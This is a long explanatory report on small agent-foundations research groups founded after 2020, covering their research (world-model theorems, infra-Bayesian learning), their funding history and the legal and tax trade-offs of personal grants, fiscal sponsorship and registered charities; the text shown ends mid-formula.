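# Small organisations founded after 2020 to house theoretical research on agency

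## What are these groups, and what do they study?

Agency research is theoretical work on what an agent is, and on when a system has goals, beliefs or a model of its world. Much of it is called "agent foundations". Many of its researchers took it up out of concern about artificial intelligence, and they hope a mathematical theory of agents will help keep very capable AI systems safe. Since 2020 a few of them have set up very small organisations for this work, including ALTER in Israel and its offshoot CORAL, Dovetail Research, Orthogonal, and the British company Aligned AI. Not all of these groups are nonprofits, although they are usually listed together as nonprofits, and the legal form of two of them is unknown.

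In an interview with Will Petillo, Vanessa Kosoy, the mathematician who leads CORAL, informally defined an agent as a system that has particular goals, learns sophisticated models of the world around it, and uses those models to plan far ahead. By this definition, humans are agents, and aliens might be too. But "goal", "model" and "plan" are hardly clearer than "agent", so researchers can't prove much about agents until they define these words exactly. Much agency research consists of proposing such definitions and working out their consequences.

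### Do capable agents need a model of the world?

A typical question in the field is whether a system that reliably reaches many different goals must contain a model of its surroundings. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that it need not, because the world is its own best model and intelligent behaviour can arise from a direct loop between perception and action. Engineers have since trained quite general agents without building in an explicit model, which seems to support Brooks, although there is growing evidence that such agents form implicit models anyway. Part of the difficulty is terminology. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use "world model" for video generators, learned simulators and several other things.

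Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) made the question precise and answered it in *General agents contain world models*. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. In each state the agent chooses an action, which leads to one state or another with fixed probabilities. They define a world model as a set of estimates of these probabilities with a known limit on the error. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the length of the longest sequence. In their example, a maintenance robot's goal is either to repair a broken machine by carrying out steps in order, or to find an engineer and report the fault.

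An agent, in this setting, is any rule that takes a goal and the history so far and outputs an action. Richens and colleagues require only that it be competent, meaning that for every goal up to some depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have, where δ is the failure rate. They assume nothing about its training or internal design.

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose that a robot can push a door which opens with some probability, and that an observer who does not know this probability sets an either-or task. Either the robot starts by raising its left arm, and the door then opens at most k times in 100 pushes, or it starts by raising its right arm, and the door opens more than k times. A competent robot goes for whichever branch is likelier to succeed, and the arm it raises gives the choice away. If the door opens 70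 per cent of the time, the robot will raise its right arm when k is 50 and its left arm when k is 90, and it will switch somewhere near 70. An observer who repeats the task for every k can therefore read the probability off the robot's behaviour. By doing the same for every state and action the observer can reconstruct the whole environment, to within the following error:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

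Here P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate. For the door, with a failure rate of 10 per cent, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of depth 101 and about 0.007 for goals of depth 10,001. So the further ahead an agent can reliably plan, the better the model an observer can extract from it. But for a rare transition that happens once in a thousand times, the permitted error at depth 101 is about 0.005, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may know nothing useful about it.

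The answer is then a qualified yes. Richens and colleagues also prove that the theorem fails for agents that care only about the very next step: no procedure can recover anything about the probabilities from such an agent's behaviour, however well it performs. Santiago Cifuentes, working at Dovetail, extended the theorem in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) to agents that randomise their choices and to environments that the agent sees only in part. An agent cannot avoid learning about its world by acting partly at random, although the model that an observer recovers from it is less accurate.

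"Contain" here means that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, taken over a great many possible goals. The theorem does not show that the agent has a component resembling a map, or that it consults one when it plans. Richens and colleagues, who produced the original result, work at Google DeepMind, so agency research is not confined to small organisations.

### Arguments over its usefulness

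The main argument for such theory is that experience with today's AI systems may be a poor guide to later ones. Kosoy told Petillo that one cannot reliably extrapolate a trend without a theory of what produces it, because behaviour may change abruptly and without warning, and with dangerous systems it could then be too late to correct the mistake. Algorithms are also mathematical objects, so researchers can study them before anyone runs them. Kosoy hopes eventually to define an "aligned" agent rigorously and to prove that certain algorithms produce one, or at least to rest their safety on well-supported conjectures, as cryptographers do with their codes. Dovetail's *Our research agenda* describes a related aim, to turn the informal arguments that AI threatens human survival into theorems that sceptical engineers could check. In *Agent foundations*, Dovetail's leader, Alex Altair, compares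 the work to Alan Turing's theory of computation, which Turing reached by thinking about what computation is and not, as far as Altair can tell, by doing experiments. The world-model theorem gives the case for theory some support, since it covers every agent that meets its conditions, including agents that nobody has built yet.

Doubters make two complaints. The first is that nothing ties the mathematics to reality. Altair finds it hard even to think how experiments would be relevant, and a self-described outsider to AI safety replied to Altair's essay that this is exactly the problem. Most elegant mathematics never finds a use, the reader argued, and people remember Turing and Einstein because they were exceptions. Computation may be an unusually easy idea to formalise. And a theory of agency that doesn't explain humans or present-day AI gives no reason for confidence about future machines.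 This is a serious objection to much of the field, but it has less force against the world-model theorem, which comes with a procedure for testing trained agents. Richens and colleagues ran it and recovered accurate models even from agents much less competent than the theorem requires. The second complaint is about time. Jeremy Gillen, in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, concedes that the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and ranks efforts to delay it above technical research. Kosoy's more hopeful view rested on the expectation that dangerous AI was still several decades away. Anyone who rejects that forecast has much less reason to fund the theory.

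### Who paid for the work around 2020

In 2020 few organisations employed people to do this research. The most important was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and was among the first organisations to treat advanced AI as a threat to human survival. By MIRI's own account, agent foundations became its focus in 2013. Its results from those years include logical induction, a theory by Scott Garrabrant and others of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. Between 2017 and 2020 MIRI moved its main effort to a more engineering-heavy line of research, so agency theory was no longer its first priority even before it began to withdraw. It still had a large budget by the standards of the field. MIRI (2024) put its yearly spending on all its work in 2019–2023 at between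 $5.4 million and $7.7 million, with the peak in 2020.

A few others held university posts, including Stuart Armstrong, later a founder of Aligned AI, who worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Everyone else depended on personal grants, mainly from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a donor-financed fund that makes small grants, many of them to individuals. People who do research on such grants, with no employer or host institution, are called independent researchers. After years in the software industry, Kosoy began writing about the theory of agents in her free time. MIRI then offered to pay for some of this work, and LTFF support later allowed her to do it full time.

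MIRI withdrew gradually. It says it began to scale back its alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people want, in "late 2020 and 2021". In 2023 it began to turn towards public awareness and governance, having concluded that alignment research, both its own and other people's, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. The Agent Foundations team stayed until the end of June 2024. MIRI explained that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would yield significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered keeping the team as an independent group, with MIRI as its fiscal sponsor (a registered charity that receives and administers money for a project without charitable status), but decided against it.

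Four of the five small groups had either started or announced themselves before the team left MIRI, so its departure cannot have prompted them. The scaling back that began in late 2020 is a more plausible influence, at least judging by the timing. MIRI's funding did not stop altogether. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a later funding application by Kosoy, still lists MIRI among the previous year's sources of support.

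Members of the old team left to become independent researchers, and three of them, Garrabrant, Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat, have since joined Gillen at a nonprofit called Resolution. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported its launch in June 2026 under an earlier name, Sequent. Resolution is much larger than CORAL, which consisted of two researchers when Kosoy made that application. It has $160 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

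### The five groups

| Group | Founders | Year | Country | Legal form | Main research question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTER | David Manheim | Begun 2021, launched 2022 | Israel | Amuta, the Israeli form for a nonprofit association | In mathematics, the same question as CORAL; most of its other work is policy |
| CORAL | Vanessa Kosoy (research lead) | Separate from ALTER by mid-2025 | United States | Fiscally sponsored project | What mathematical theory describes agents that learn with limited resources? |
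| Dovetail Research | Alex Altair | About 2024 | Unknown; members in the US and UK | Unknown; began as a group paid from one person's grant | What structure, such as a world model, must an agent have? |
| Orthogonal | Tamsin Leake | 2023 | Unknown; "based in Europe" | Calls itself a nonprofit; registered form unknown | How could one write down a goal that a powerful AI could safely pursue? |
| Aligned AI | Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman | Announced 2022 | United Kingdom | Benefit corporation | How can an AI carry human values correctly into new situations? |

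Most of these groups are usually described as nonprofits, but Aligned AI is a benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose legal purpose includes a public benefit as well as returns to its owners. The Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) is the clearest example of a nonprofit, since ALTER (2022) announced that it had incorporated as an amuta, an Israeli nonprofit association. The Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) is harder to classify. ALTER (2025) calls Kosoy's team "a separate organization", but the fundraising page *Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) Project* describes a fiscally sponsored project in Wilmington, Delaware. The two descriptions are compatible if the first means only that the team no longer belongs to ALTER.

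There is less evidence about the legal status of the remaining two, Orthogonal and Dovetail. Orthogonal introduced itself as a nonprofit, but this could describe its intent as well as its legal status, and it doesn't establish where or whether the group registered. Dovetail calls itself a research group and describes its leader, Altair, as an independent researcher, which suggests that it had no legal entity for some time. Orthogonal is not connected to the similarly named Orthogonal Research and Education Laboratory, nor is Dovetail Research connected to the Dovetail Impact Foundation.

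The groups also differ in what they study. CORAL and Dovetail work on the nature of agents in general, and Dovetail describes all of its research as purely mathematical. Orthogonal and Aligned AI start with the problem of what goals or values an AI should have and how to get them into it. ALTER is harder to classify because agency research was only ever one of its activities. In 2024 it was also working on AI standards, biological risks and the iodisation of salt in Israel, and it was already splitting off the mathematics more fully. Even after the split, the research was not sharply divided. In her profile on a discussion forum, *Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy lists her posts as research lead at CORAL, director of AI research at ALTER and doctoral student at the Technion, an Israeli university, and says her research in all three places is "one and the same".

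## Why set up an organisation instead of staying on personal grants?

Kosoy does the same research in all three posts, so the organisations around her can't exist to change what she works on. Agency research needs no laboratory and little equipment. Its main cost is people's time, which a personal grant can pay for. The founders of ALTER, Dovetail and Orthogonal had each received a personal grant from the LTFF, and they had quite different reasons for setting up organisations.

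### What the founders wanted

David Manheim wanted an institution in Israel, and in 2022 ALTER announced that it would build up "an academic and policy focus" there on preventing global catastrophes. Manheim was planning a conference with a joint centre of the University of Haifa and the Technion to interest Israeli academics in AI safety. He hoped to follow it with grants and other support for people who wanted to enter the field. The early hires were an operations manager and one researcher, who would work on Kosoy's programme. An individual could have done the mathematical research, but could hardly have hosted the conference or passed money on to others.

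Altair set up Dovetail because there were far more problems worth studying than one person could get through. Altair wanted Dovetail to be defined by its agenda rather than its members, and saw no reason to be its public face. But Altair also intended to keep a say in which problems it funded, so in practice one person still controlled the agenda. Making Dovetail a real organisation mainly meant having enough money to hire people full-time for at least a year, and had little to do with registration.

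Leake founded Orthogonal in 2023 mainly to work on QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"), a proposal for writing down a goal that a powerful AI could safely pursue. Leake expected significant progress within "months to years". Several researchers already intended to work full-time, and a fellowship would let others try the work out, if Orthogonal could find the money. Leake also worried that publishing some results might help others build more powerful AI, and wanted rules for sharing such results inside the group, which make more sense for a team than for people working alone.

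Only Manheim's aim clearly required a registered body. At first, Altair needed just a website and a bank account. Leake mostly needed money for salaries, which a fiscal sponsor could have received and paid out.

### What an organisation adds

The clearest gain is access to money that donors have set aside for charities. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) organises grant rounds in which several recommenders divide donors' money among applicants. It cannot recommend a grant to an individual unless that person already has an agreement with a fiscal sponsor. Tax law may be part of the reason, because some of the money comes from donor-advised funds, which are accounts at charities from which donors suggest grants. *Donor Advised Funds*, a subchapter of the United States Code (2023), imposes a 20 per cent tax on the charity for any payment from such an account to a "natural person". A manager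 who knowingly approves the payment owes another 5 per cent, up to $10,000. Payments to public charities are exempt. Payments to a company can be exempt too, but only if they have a charitable purpose and the charity monitors how the company spends them.

Even funds that do pay individuals can find it a burden. In 2025 EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, told applicants that it was handling requests from American and British charities first and that others should allow extra time. The LTFF announced in August 2026 that it was closing. Its outgoing lead, Caleb Parikh, wrote in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that some of the most exciting grants, including grants to individuals, had been legally complex. He added that many of these unusual grants had taken disproportionate time and created disproportionate risk for the fund's host charity, the Centre for Effective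 Altruism.

Individuals can still apply for grants elsewhere. EA Funds has opened a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which accepts applications from them. In mid-2026 Oliver Habryka, one of the LTFF's managers, launched a platform where several funders share the cost of grants. According to its launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, applicants don't need charitable status. A company attached to the platform can sign contracts with recipients that aren't charities, and funders normally pay 5 per cent on top of each grant. A theorist who needs money at the end of 2026 therefore has less reason to form a charity than SFF's rule suggests.

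An organisation's advantage in hiring is less clear-cut, because an individual can pay people too. Altair paid research fellows by the hour out of a $60,000 personal grant. But Altair had to declare the money as personal income, and the fellows had no assurance of work once the grant ran out. An organisation with its own payroll takes over an employer's duties and can make longer commitments if it has the funds. When ALTER offered its mathematician a job in 2022, it had grants to cover most of its operations for the next 18 months.

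Organisations can also take on research contracts. An individual can sign one too, but would carry the whole obligation alone. By the end of 2024, ALTER expected nearly all its 2025 income to come from two contracts, one with the research institute RAND and the other for work paid for by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research. Manheim had sought contract income partly because it comes with fewer restrictions than grants. For instance, ALTER used it to pay for a lobbyist on salt iodisation, which had been difficult to fund from grants.

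Whether an organisation outlasts a single grant depends mostly on its savings. In 2022 ALTER planned to keep part of an SFF grant as an operating reserve, and expected its money to last through 2024. That forecast was about right. By the end of 2024 ALTER had very little left and did not know whether its contracts would continue beyond October 2025, and SFF's main round had just given it nothing. One evaluator said that Israel was not a priority country, and another that organisations with several priorities were harder to assess. ALTER replied that its policy work was almost entirely international. Its local base and its breadth were Manheim's reasons for founding it, but a lone researcher with a single project would have avoided both objections.

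There is little evidence that a group's name helps with recruitment. In *Research Fellowship (2026)*, a call to applicants in the UK, Dovetail offered a ten-week, remote-first fellowship under its own name. But its founder, Altair, had drawn 14 applicants to an earlier fellowship before Dovetail had a website, so the name was not essential. It may matter more once other people run the programme.

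### Five legal arrangements

| Arrangement | Who holds the money | Who employs the staff | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal grant | The researcher | Nobody employs the researcher, who may hire helpers | The researcher, personally |
| Fiscal sponsorship | The sponsor, in a fund reserved for the project | The sponsor | The sponsor |
| Registered nonprofit | The nonprofit | The nonprofit | The nonprofit |
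| Company | The company | The company | The company; its owners normally risk only what they put in |
| Contract through a sponsor, with a subcontractor | The sponsor, which pays the subcontractor its share | Each body employs its own people | The sponsor to the funder, and the subcontractor to the sponsor |

With a personal grant, the funder approves an application, agrees terms with the researcher and pays the money into the researcher's own bank account. The researcher declares it as income and pays the tax. *Apply for an ACX Grant 2025* (2025), a call for applications from the blog Astral Codex Ten, advises Americans to expect tax at their usual rate. The researcher manages the remaining money and is responsible for any debts or disputes.

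In fiscal sponsorship, a project makes an agreement with a charity, which becomes its sponsor. In the full version, which American lawyers call "Model A", the project legally becomes part of the sponsor. Ashgro, a US charity that sponsors AI safety projects, employs the project's leader, does the accounts and handles legal and tax compliance, according to its *FAQs*. Funders pay the sponsor, which puts the money in a fund reserved for the project, takes its fee, and pays salaries and bills from the rest. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship* explains that the sponsor is also liable for the project's unpaid bills, claims by the project's staff and any infringement of intellectual property. The sponsor may charge the project extra for special insurance, legal advice or the cost of a lawsuit.

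In return, the project gives up some control. Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) notes that some sponsors supervise projects closely and restrict how they use their funds, while others give them more autonomy. Ashgro's projects cannot back election candidates and can do only limited work to influence legislation. These limits would matter little to a group proving theorems, but a good deal to one interested in salt policy, as ALTER is.

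The founders of a registered nonprofit have to write its rules, appoint a board, register it, and apply for tax exemption where the law offers it, all by themselves, before it can receive charitable money and hire people. More work may remain after registration. ALTER had already incorporated in 2022 when it complained of a "byzantine mess" of requirements it still had to meet before it could function properly.

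A company is usually simpler to register, and it can take investment and sell products as well as receive grants. Its directors owe duties to its owners, and in a benefit corporation such as Aligned AI they must also consider its public purpose. SFF can normally recommend funding to companies only if they are in the US, the UK, Canada or Australia. The funder takes no shares in return for these grants.

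ALTER's work for ARIA combined a sponsor with a subcontractor. ARIA contracted with Ashgro, which subcontracted part of the work to ALTER. ALTER employed Kosoy, who directed the research and managed a team based in the US. This let an Israeli organisation employ the leader of a largely American project, but it also meant a second agreement and a second organisation to run. The subcontract included a little of Manheim's time for management.

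### What would be left of $100,000?

Suppose an American project receives $100,000 to pay a lead researcher and two part-time assistants for a year. The comparison below leaves out income tax, which would be broadly similar in each case, as well as state charges, insurance and benefits. It includes the federal payroll tax for public pensions and health insurance, which is 15.3 per cent at these levels of pay. According to *How the Social Security Wage Base Will Affect Your Payroll Taxes*, an employer and an employee each pay half the tax, while a self-employed person pays all of it.

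If the lead takes the grant as personal income, the lead might pay each assistant $20,000 as a contractor and deduct the $40,000 as a business cost. That leaves a profit of $60,000. The method in Credit Karma's *What is self-employment tax?* applies the tax to 92.35 per cent of profit:

$60,000 × 0.9235 × 0.153 ≈ $8,480

Each assistant owes about $2,830 on the same basis, so the three of them keep about $85,900 in total. This assumes the assistants are contractors. If the law treats them as employees, the lead has to run a payroll.

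A fiscal sponsor takes its fee first. Ashgro typically charges 5 to 10 per cent. Tides, a large general sponsor, charges 9 per cent, or 15 per cent on government money because of the extra auditing. The sponsor advertised in *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* charges about 7 per cent and wants projects that spend at least $100,000 a year. On $100,000, a 7 per cent fee is $7,000. The remaining $93,000 covers wages of about $86,400 and the employer's half of the payroll tax, about $6,600. After paying their own half, the employees keep about $79,800. With Ashgro's fees, they would keep between $77,200 and $81,500.

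A new charity has to apply to the Internal Revenue Service for tax exemption. The application costs $600 on the full form and $275 on the short one, according to the IRS's *How much is the user fee for an exemption application?*. This project needs the full form because the short one is only for bodies with annual receipts of $50,000 or less, as The Tax Adviser's *IRS application fee for small exempt organizations* (2016) explains. Wiss' *Form 1023 vs. 1023-EZ* (2026) adds that the full form takes significantly longer to process. The charity must also file a return every year, though one of this size can file a simplified version, according to the IRS's *Supporting Statement*.

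If the lead does all the paperwork unpaid, the three researchers keep about $85,300. That is unrealistic for long, because the paperwork takes time away from research. Tides estimates that a well-run independent nonprofit spends 20 to 30 per cent of its revenue on administration and overheads, which would leave between $60,100 and $68,600. Tides sells fiscal sponsorship as an alternative, so it has an interest in a high estimate, and three theorists without an office could probably spend less on overheads.

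| | Personal income | Fiscal sponsor at 7% | New charity, unpaid administration | New charity, 20–30% overheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fees and overheads | $0 | $7,000 | $600 | $20,000–30,000 |
| Payroll tax, both halves | $14,100 | $13,200 | $14,100 | $11,400–9,900 |
| Left for the three researchers, before income tax | $85,900 | $79,800 | $85,300 | $68,600–60,100 |

Sponsorship therefore leaves the team with about $6,100 less than a personal grant would. It doesn't save them payroll tax, because the employer's half still comes out of the grant. In return, they get a payroll, someone else to bear the liability, and access to donors who can't or won't pay individuals. The last point is decisive for a donor-advised fund, because paying $100,000 directly to the lead would cost the charity that runs the account another $20,000 in tax.

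A new charity is cheaper than the sponsor only if its running costs stay below about $7,000 a year, which would not buy much of an administrator's time. Growth doesn't necessarily change this, because some sponsors charge large projects a lower rate. On the scale in the Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Rethink Charity*, a project with $1 million would pay $42,000, or 4.2 per cent. A very small group that only wants to do mathematics therefore has little financial reason to register a charity.

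### The case for staying independent

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment and the theory of agency, argued for working independently in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021). Wentworth expected to earn about $90,000 that year and set the research agenda alone. Wentworth spent about a day on each grant application and usually heard back in about a month, with no employer and almost none of the bureaucracy of a university.

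Wentworth's deeper argument for working independently is that researchers don't yet agree on how to frame the central problems of agency, let alone solve them. An employee generally works within a framework that someone senior has chosen, and that framework may be wrong. Someone on a personal grant can start from economics or systems biology, as Wentworth did, and change direction without persuading a board. Another independent researcher agreed that parts of alignment research suit people who work this way, but others who advise newcomers suspect that most people get more done in groups.

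Parikh's account of leaving the LTFF somewhat supports the worry about institutions, although it concerns grantmaking, not research. Working inside a larger charity, Parikh ended up "shaping what I was willing to consider" around what the charity could comfortably handle. Parikh thought this was a reasonable trade for the charity to make, but didn't want to keep making it personally.

Independent researchers still have a good deal of work to do besides research. Wentworth could write a grant application in a day because the ideas behind it were already public, but warned newcomers that they would have to write at length about their strategy before getting funded. By Wentworth's account, LTFF applicants generally needed an unusually clear proposal, a reference from someone the fund's managers trusted, or a visible body of writing. Wentworth left a data science job in late 2018 and received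 a first grant only in late 2019, though part of that year went to trying other things. Personal grants can also cause tax problems. One LTFF grantee living in Brazil had to consult a local tax lawyer.

A fiscal sponsor can take over much of a researcher's paperwork without requiring them to found anything. In a testimonial on Ashgro's *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*, the coordinator of one sponsored project credits Ashgro with "shielding us from bureaucracy". Sponsors choose their own testimonials, but this one matches how their terms divide the work. Wanting to avoid administration is therefore a good reason not to register a charity, but a much weaker reason not to have a sponsor.

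The stronger argument is about freedom, and how strong it is depends on what limits the research. EA Funds set up the Transformative AI Fund in the belief that AI safety will soon have more money than its organisations can use, and that it lacks organisations able to hire people and run projects. If Wentworth is right, agency research instead lacks new ways of framing its problems, which several people following one founder's plan won't necessarily supply. This objection applied most to Orthogonal, because Leake wanted to hire mainly for a single proposal. Altair let Dovetail's first fellows choose the projects that interested them most. All four chose different ones, which left them with less to collaborate on, and Altair struggled to keep up with the technical side of their work.

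## How did ALTER's mathematics team become a separate organisation, CORAL?

Kosoy's programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, is an attempt to build a mathematical theory of agents based on machine learning theory. In 2022 ALTER planned to support it with a single position, alongside conferences and policy work. By mid-2025 the programme had its own organisation, CORAL. ALTER described the change in updates posted about every six months. The separation was gradual and is still incomplete. Most of the work moved to the United States, but Kosoy, who leads it, joined ALTER's payroll in Israel.

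### From one hire to an American project

By the time ALTER registered as an amuta in 2022, the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had given it a separate grant to hire a mathematician to work on Kosoy's agenda. A candidate had accepted the job and was likely to start that autumn. FTX went bankrupt in November. ALTER later reached a settlement with the company and returned the money it had not yet spent or committed.

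By the end of 2023, the mathematics also had a separate programme, which ALTER announced as a "new, independent program based in the US". Its purpose was to promote mathematical research on alignment, and Ashgro was its fiscal sponsor. The programme had hired Gergely Szucs, who was finishing a project on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a version of Kosoy's theory for agents that are part of the physical world. It was also managing some earlier funding for a researcher to work with Kosoy. ALTER did not say whether this funding was what remained of the FTX grant or a replacement for it.

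The new programme was less independent of ALTER than the word "independent" implied. Kosoy sat on ALTER's board, and ALTER was still deciding how to divide its latest grants between its own projects and the American programme. But the programme was useful as a way to pay for learning theory outside Israel.

In mid-2024 ALTER called the American mathematics team "ALTER-US, our sister-project" and reported a second hire, Alex Appel. Appel had already written the original series of posts on infra-Bayesianism with Kosoy, according to the host of AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk. Szucs had posted work applying infra-Bayesian physicalism to the interpretation of quantum physics. ALTER judged the research directions promising but reported no other concrete outputs from the American staff in that half-year. It also described the mathematics as "not part of ALTER" and said it would split the work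 off more fully.

Kosoy, who led the American team, joined ALTER as a researcher in 2024 to work on ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, under the subcontract from Ashgro. She was working for the Israeli association at the end of that year, while her team was leaving it.

In mid-2025, ALTER announced that Kosoy's team had become a separate organisation, CORAL, with additional support, although ALTER would still help with its administration. Szucs left at about the same time to pursue interests unrelated to mathematics or AI alignment. A year later, CORAL had its own budget and research, but ALTER still paid Kosoy's salary from money raised for CORAL.

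### Money for particular purposes

ALTER gave no reason for the split in its updates from the end of 2023 to mid-2026, but donors increasingly paid for mathematics and policy separately.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | $320,000, most of it later returned | Mainly ALTER's operations |
| 2022 | SFF | About $400,000 | Conferences and an operating reserve |
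| Late 2023 | Lightspeed Grants | $316,900 | Learning theory only |
| Late 2023 | SFF | A further $23,000 | General costs first, then learning theory |
| From 2024 | RAND | Contract, sum not given | Biological risks, including those involving AI |
| From 2024 | ARIA, through Ashgro | Contract, sum not given | Learning theory |
| Late 2024 | SFF, main round | Nothing | |
| Mid-2025 | Open Philanthropy and two SFF "speculation grantors" | Not given | AI policy only |

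Most of the totals come from EA Forum's short reference page, *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience*. It lists $423,000 in total from SFF and cites both the 2022 and 2023 rounds, so the figure probably includes the $23,000. ALTER described the two grants of late 2023 as overlapping parts of a single $339,900 award, so that sum already includes both. ALTER had spent or committed about a third of the initial FTX grant before the bankruptcy. If that means a third of the $320,000, ALTER kept about $107,000 and returned about $213,000. Including more than $150,000 from EA Funds, ALTER had kept roughly $1 million from these donors by the end of 2023, almost a third of it reserved for learning theory.

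In 2024 ALTER had just won $339,900, but all except $23,000 was for mathematics, and its core work was not fully funded. The RAND contract, for advice mainly on biological risks, eased the shortfall. At the end of the year SFF turned ALTER down in its main round, which had more applicants than SFF could fund. ALTER did get a small speculation grant, which SFF awards outside the main round. Larger grants came later from two speculation grantors and Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), but only for AI policy.

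ALTER's work changed along with its income. In 2024 it joined an AI safety consortium organised by NIST, the US standards institute, and took on a fellow to work on standards. By the end of that year policy and standards were its main focus, and Manheim was helping to write an international standard on human oversight of AI systems, which was nearly final by mid-2026. ALTER offered weaker evidence that its policy research had been influential. It reported a 40 per cent chance, as estimated by language models, that a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, drew directly or indirectly on ALTER's paper about audit standards boards. Such an estimate is little evidence of influence without some record of how the idea passed from the paper to the proposal.

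Policy money does not seem to have pushed the mathematicians out, because the American project existed by the end of 2023, before ALTER reported the RAND contract and well before the policy-only grants. Mathematics was also the better-funded part of ALTER's work at that point. The grant restrictions did, however, leave little funding that both sides could use. By 2025 ALTER could not have used its new grants to pay a theorist, and CORAL's donors were not offering to pay for work on standards.

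### Choosing by the worst case

The mathematics CORAL took with it is mostly infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision in which an agent's beliefs are sets of probability distributions and it judges each choice by the worst case. On AXRP, Kosoy introduced it as a way to deal with "non-realizability". A learning problem is realizable if one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly true. Much of learning theory assumes this. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) argues that the assumption is unrealistic for an agent in the physical world, which is far more complex than anything the agent could compute.

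Other agents make the difficulty worse. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each tries to learn the other's strategy from the same list of candidates. The strategy that does well against everything on the list may not be on it. If Bob adopts that strategy, Alice's list doesn't include what he is actually doing. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) call this the "grain of truth" problem in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, and say that it remains open in general.

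Infra-Bayesianism's answer is to allow hypotheses that describe only part of the world and leave the rest undetermined. Take two slot machines. Machine A pays 0.5 on average. About machine B the player knows only that its average lies between 0.4 and 0.9, and the casino may change it from one play to the next. A player who follows ordinary probability theory needs a single expected payout for B. Spreading the probability evenly over the range gives 0.65, which makes B look better than A. An infra-Bayesian player uses the lowest average that each machine could pay:

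v(A) = 0.5 and v(B) = 0.4

The worst-case choice is A, and the best payout the player can be sure of, on average, is V = 0.5. Regret is the amount by which the player falls short of this over T plays:

Regret = T × V − expected total payout

Appel and Kosoy use the largest regret that the casino could cause while keeping to the stated range. Someone who always plays A expects 500 from 1,000 plays and has no regret. Someone who always plays B might expect only 400, so the regret is 100. If B paid 0.9 throughout, the player at A would have missed out on 400, but this does not count as regret because the player had no guarantee of more than 0.5 per play.

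That seems excessively cautious. A player can do better by considering more hypotheses. Suppose it is also possible that B never averages less than 0.6. If so, V is 0.6, and always playing A earns 0.1 less per play, or 100 less over 1,000 plays. The player now does better to start with B and keep count. If B averages 0.4, about a hundred plays are enough to distinguish this from 0.6, and the player goes back to A having lost around 10. If B keeps averaging 0.7, the player stays with it and never learns whether its lower limit was 0.4 or 0.6. This does no harm, since 0.7 is more than either hypothesis guarantees.

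Appel and Kosoy argue more generally that an algorithm with low regret under every hypothesis earns at least roughly the reward that the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. A learner with vague hypotheses will still accept a low reward, and adding precise ones will usually slow its learning.

With many hypotheses some regret is unavoidable, so theorists ask how quickly it grows with the number of plays, T. If it grows in proportion to T, the learner is not improving. If it grows as √T, total regret is about 100 after 10,000 plays and 1,000 after a million, so the average regret per play falls from 0.01 to 0.001. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, which can be large.

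For two slot machines, none of this requires new mathematics. Older algorithms already ensure that a player does nearly as well as the best single machine in hindsight, even against a hostile casino. Machine A averaged at least 0.5, so the best machine did too, and the player therefore also comes close to V. Kosoy and Pathak use this reduction for any finite number of machines. But the older guarantees weaken as the number of machines grows, and they can fail badly when one action changes the situation for the next. Appel and Kosoy cite problems of this kind in which regret, measured against the best action in hindsight, must grow exponentially with the time horizon. The better argument for the theory is that it avoids this result by measuring regret against the worst-case guarantee.

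### The papers

CORAL's work on these problems started from *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy 2024), a master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In mid-2025 ALTER reported that a paper based on the thesis was about to appear in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The thesis allows any number of actions, so a learner may be unable to try them all and needs hypotheses that relate the actions to one another. In the main case, each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the probabilities of the outcomes must satisfy. The learner sees the whole outcome of an action, which may contain more information than the reward.

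Kosoy adapted a standard method known as optimism in the face of uncertainty. In its ordinary form, a player gives each machine the highest average that is still plausible and then plays the machine with the highest figure. If the figure is right, the player has found the best machine. If it is too high, the player learns this and lowers it, which cannot happen very often. Kosoy's version does the same for worst-case averages. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Appel and Kosoy give its bound as

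Regret ≤ Z² × (1/s + 1) × R × √(WT)

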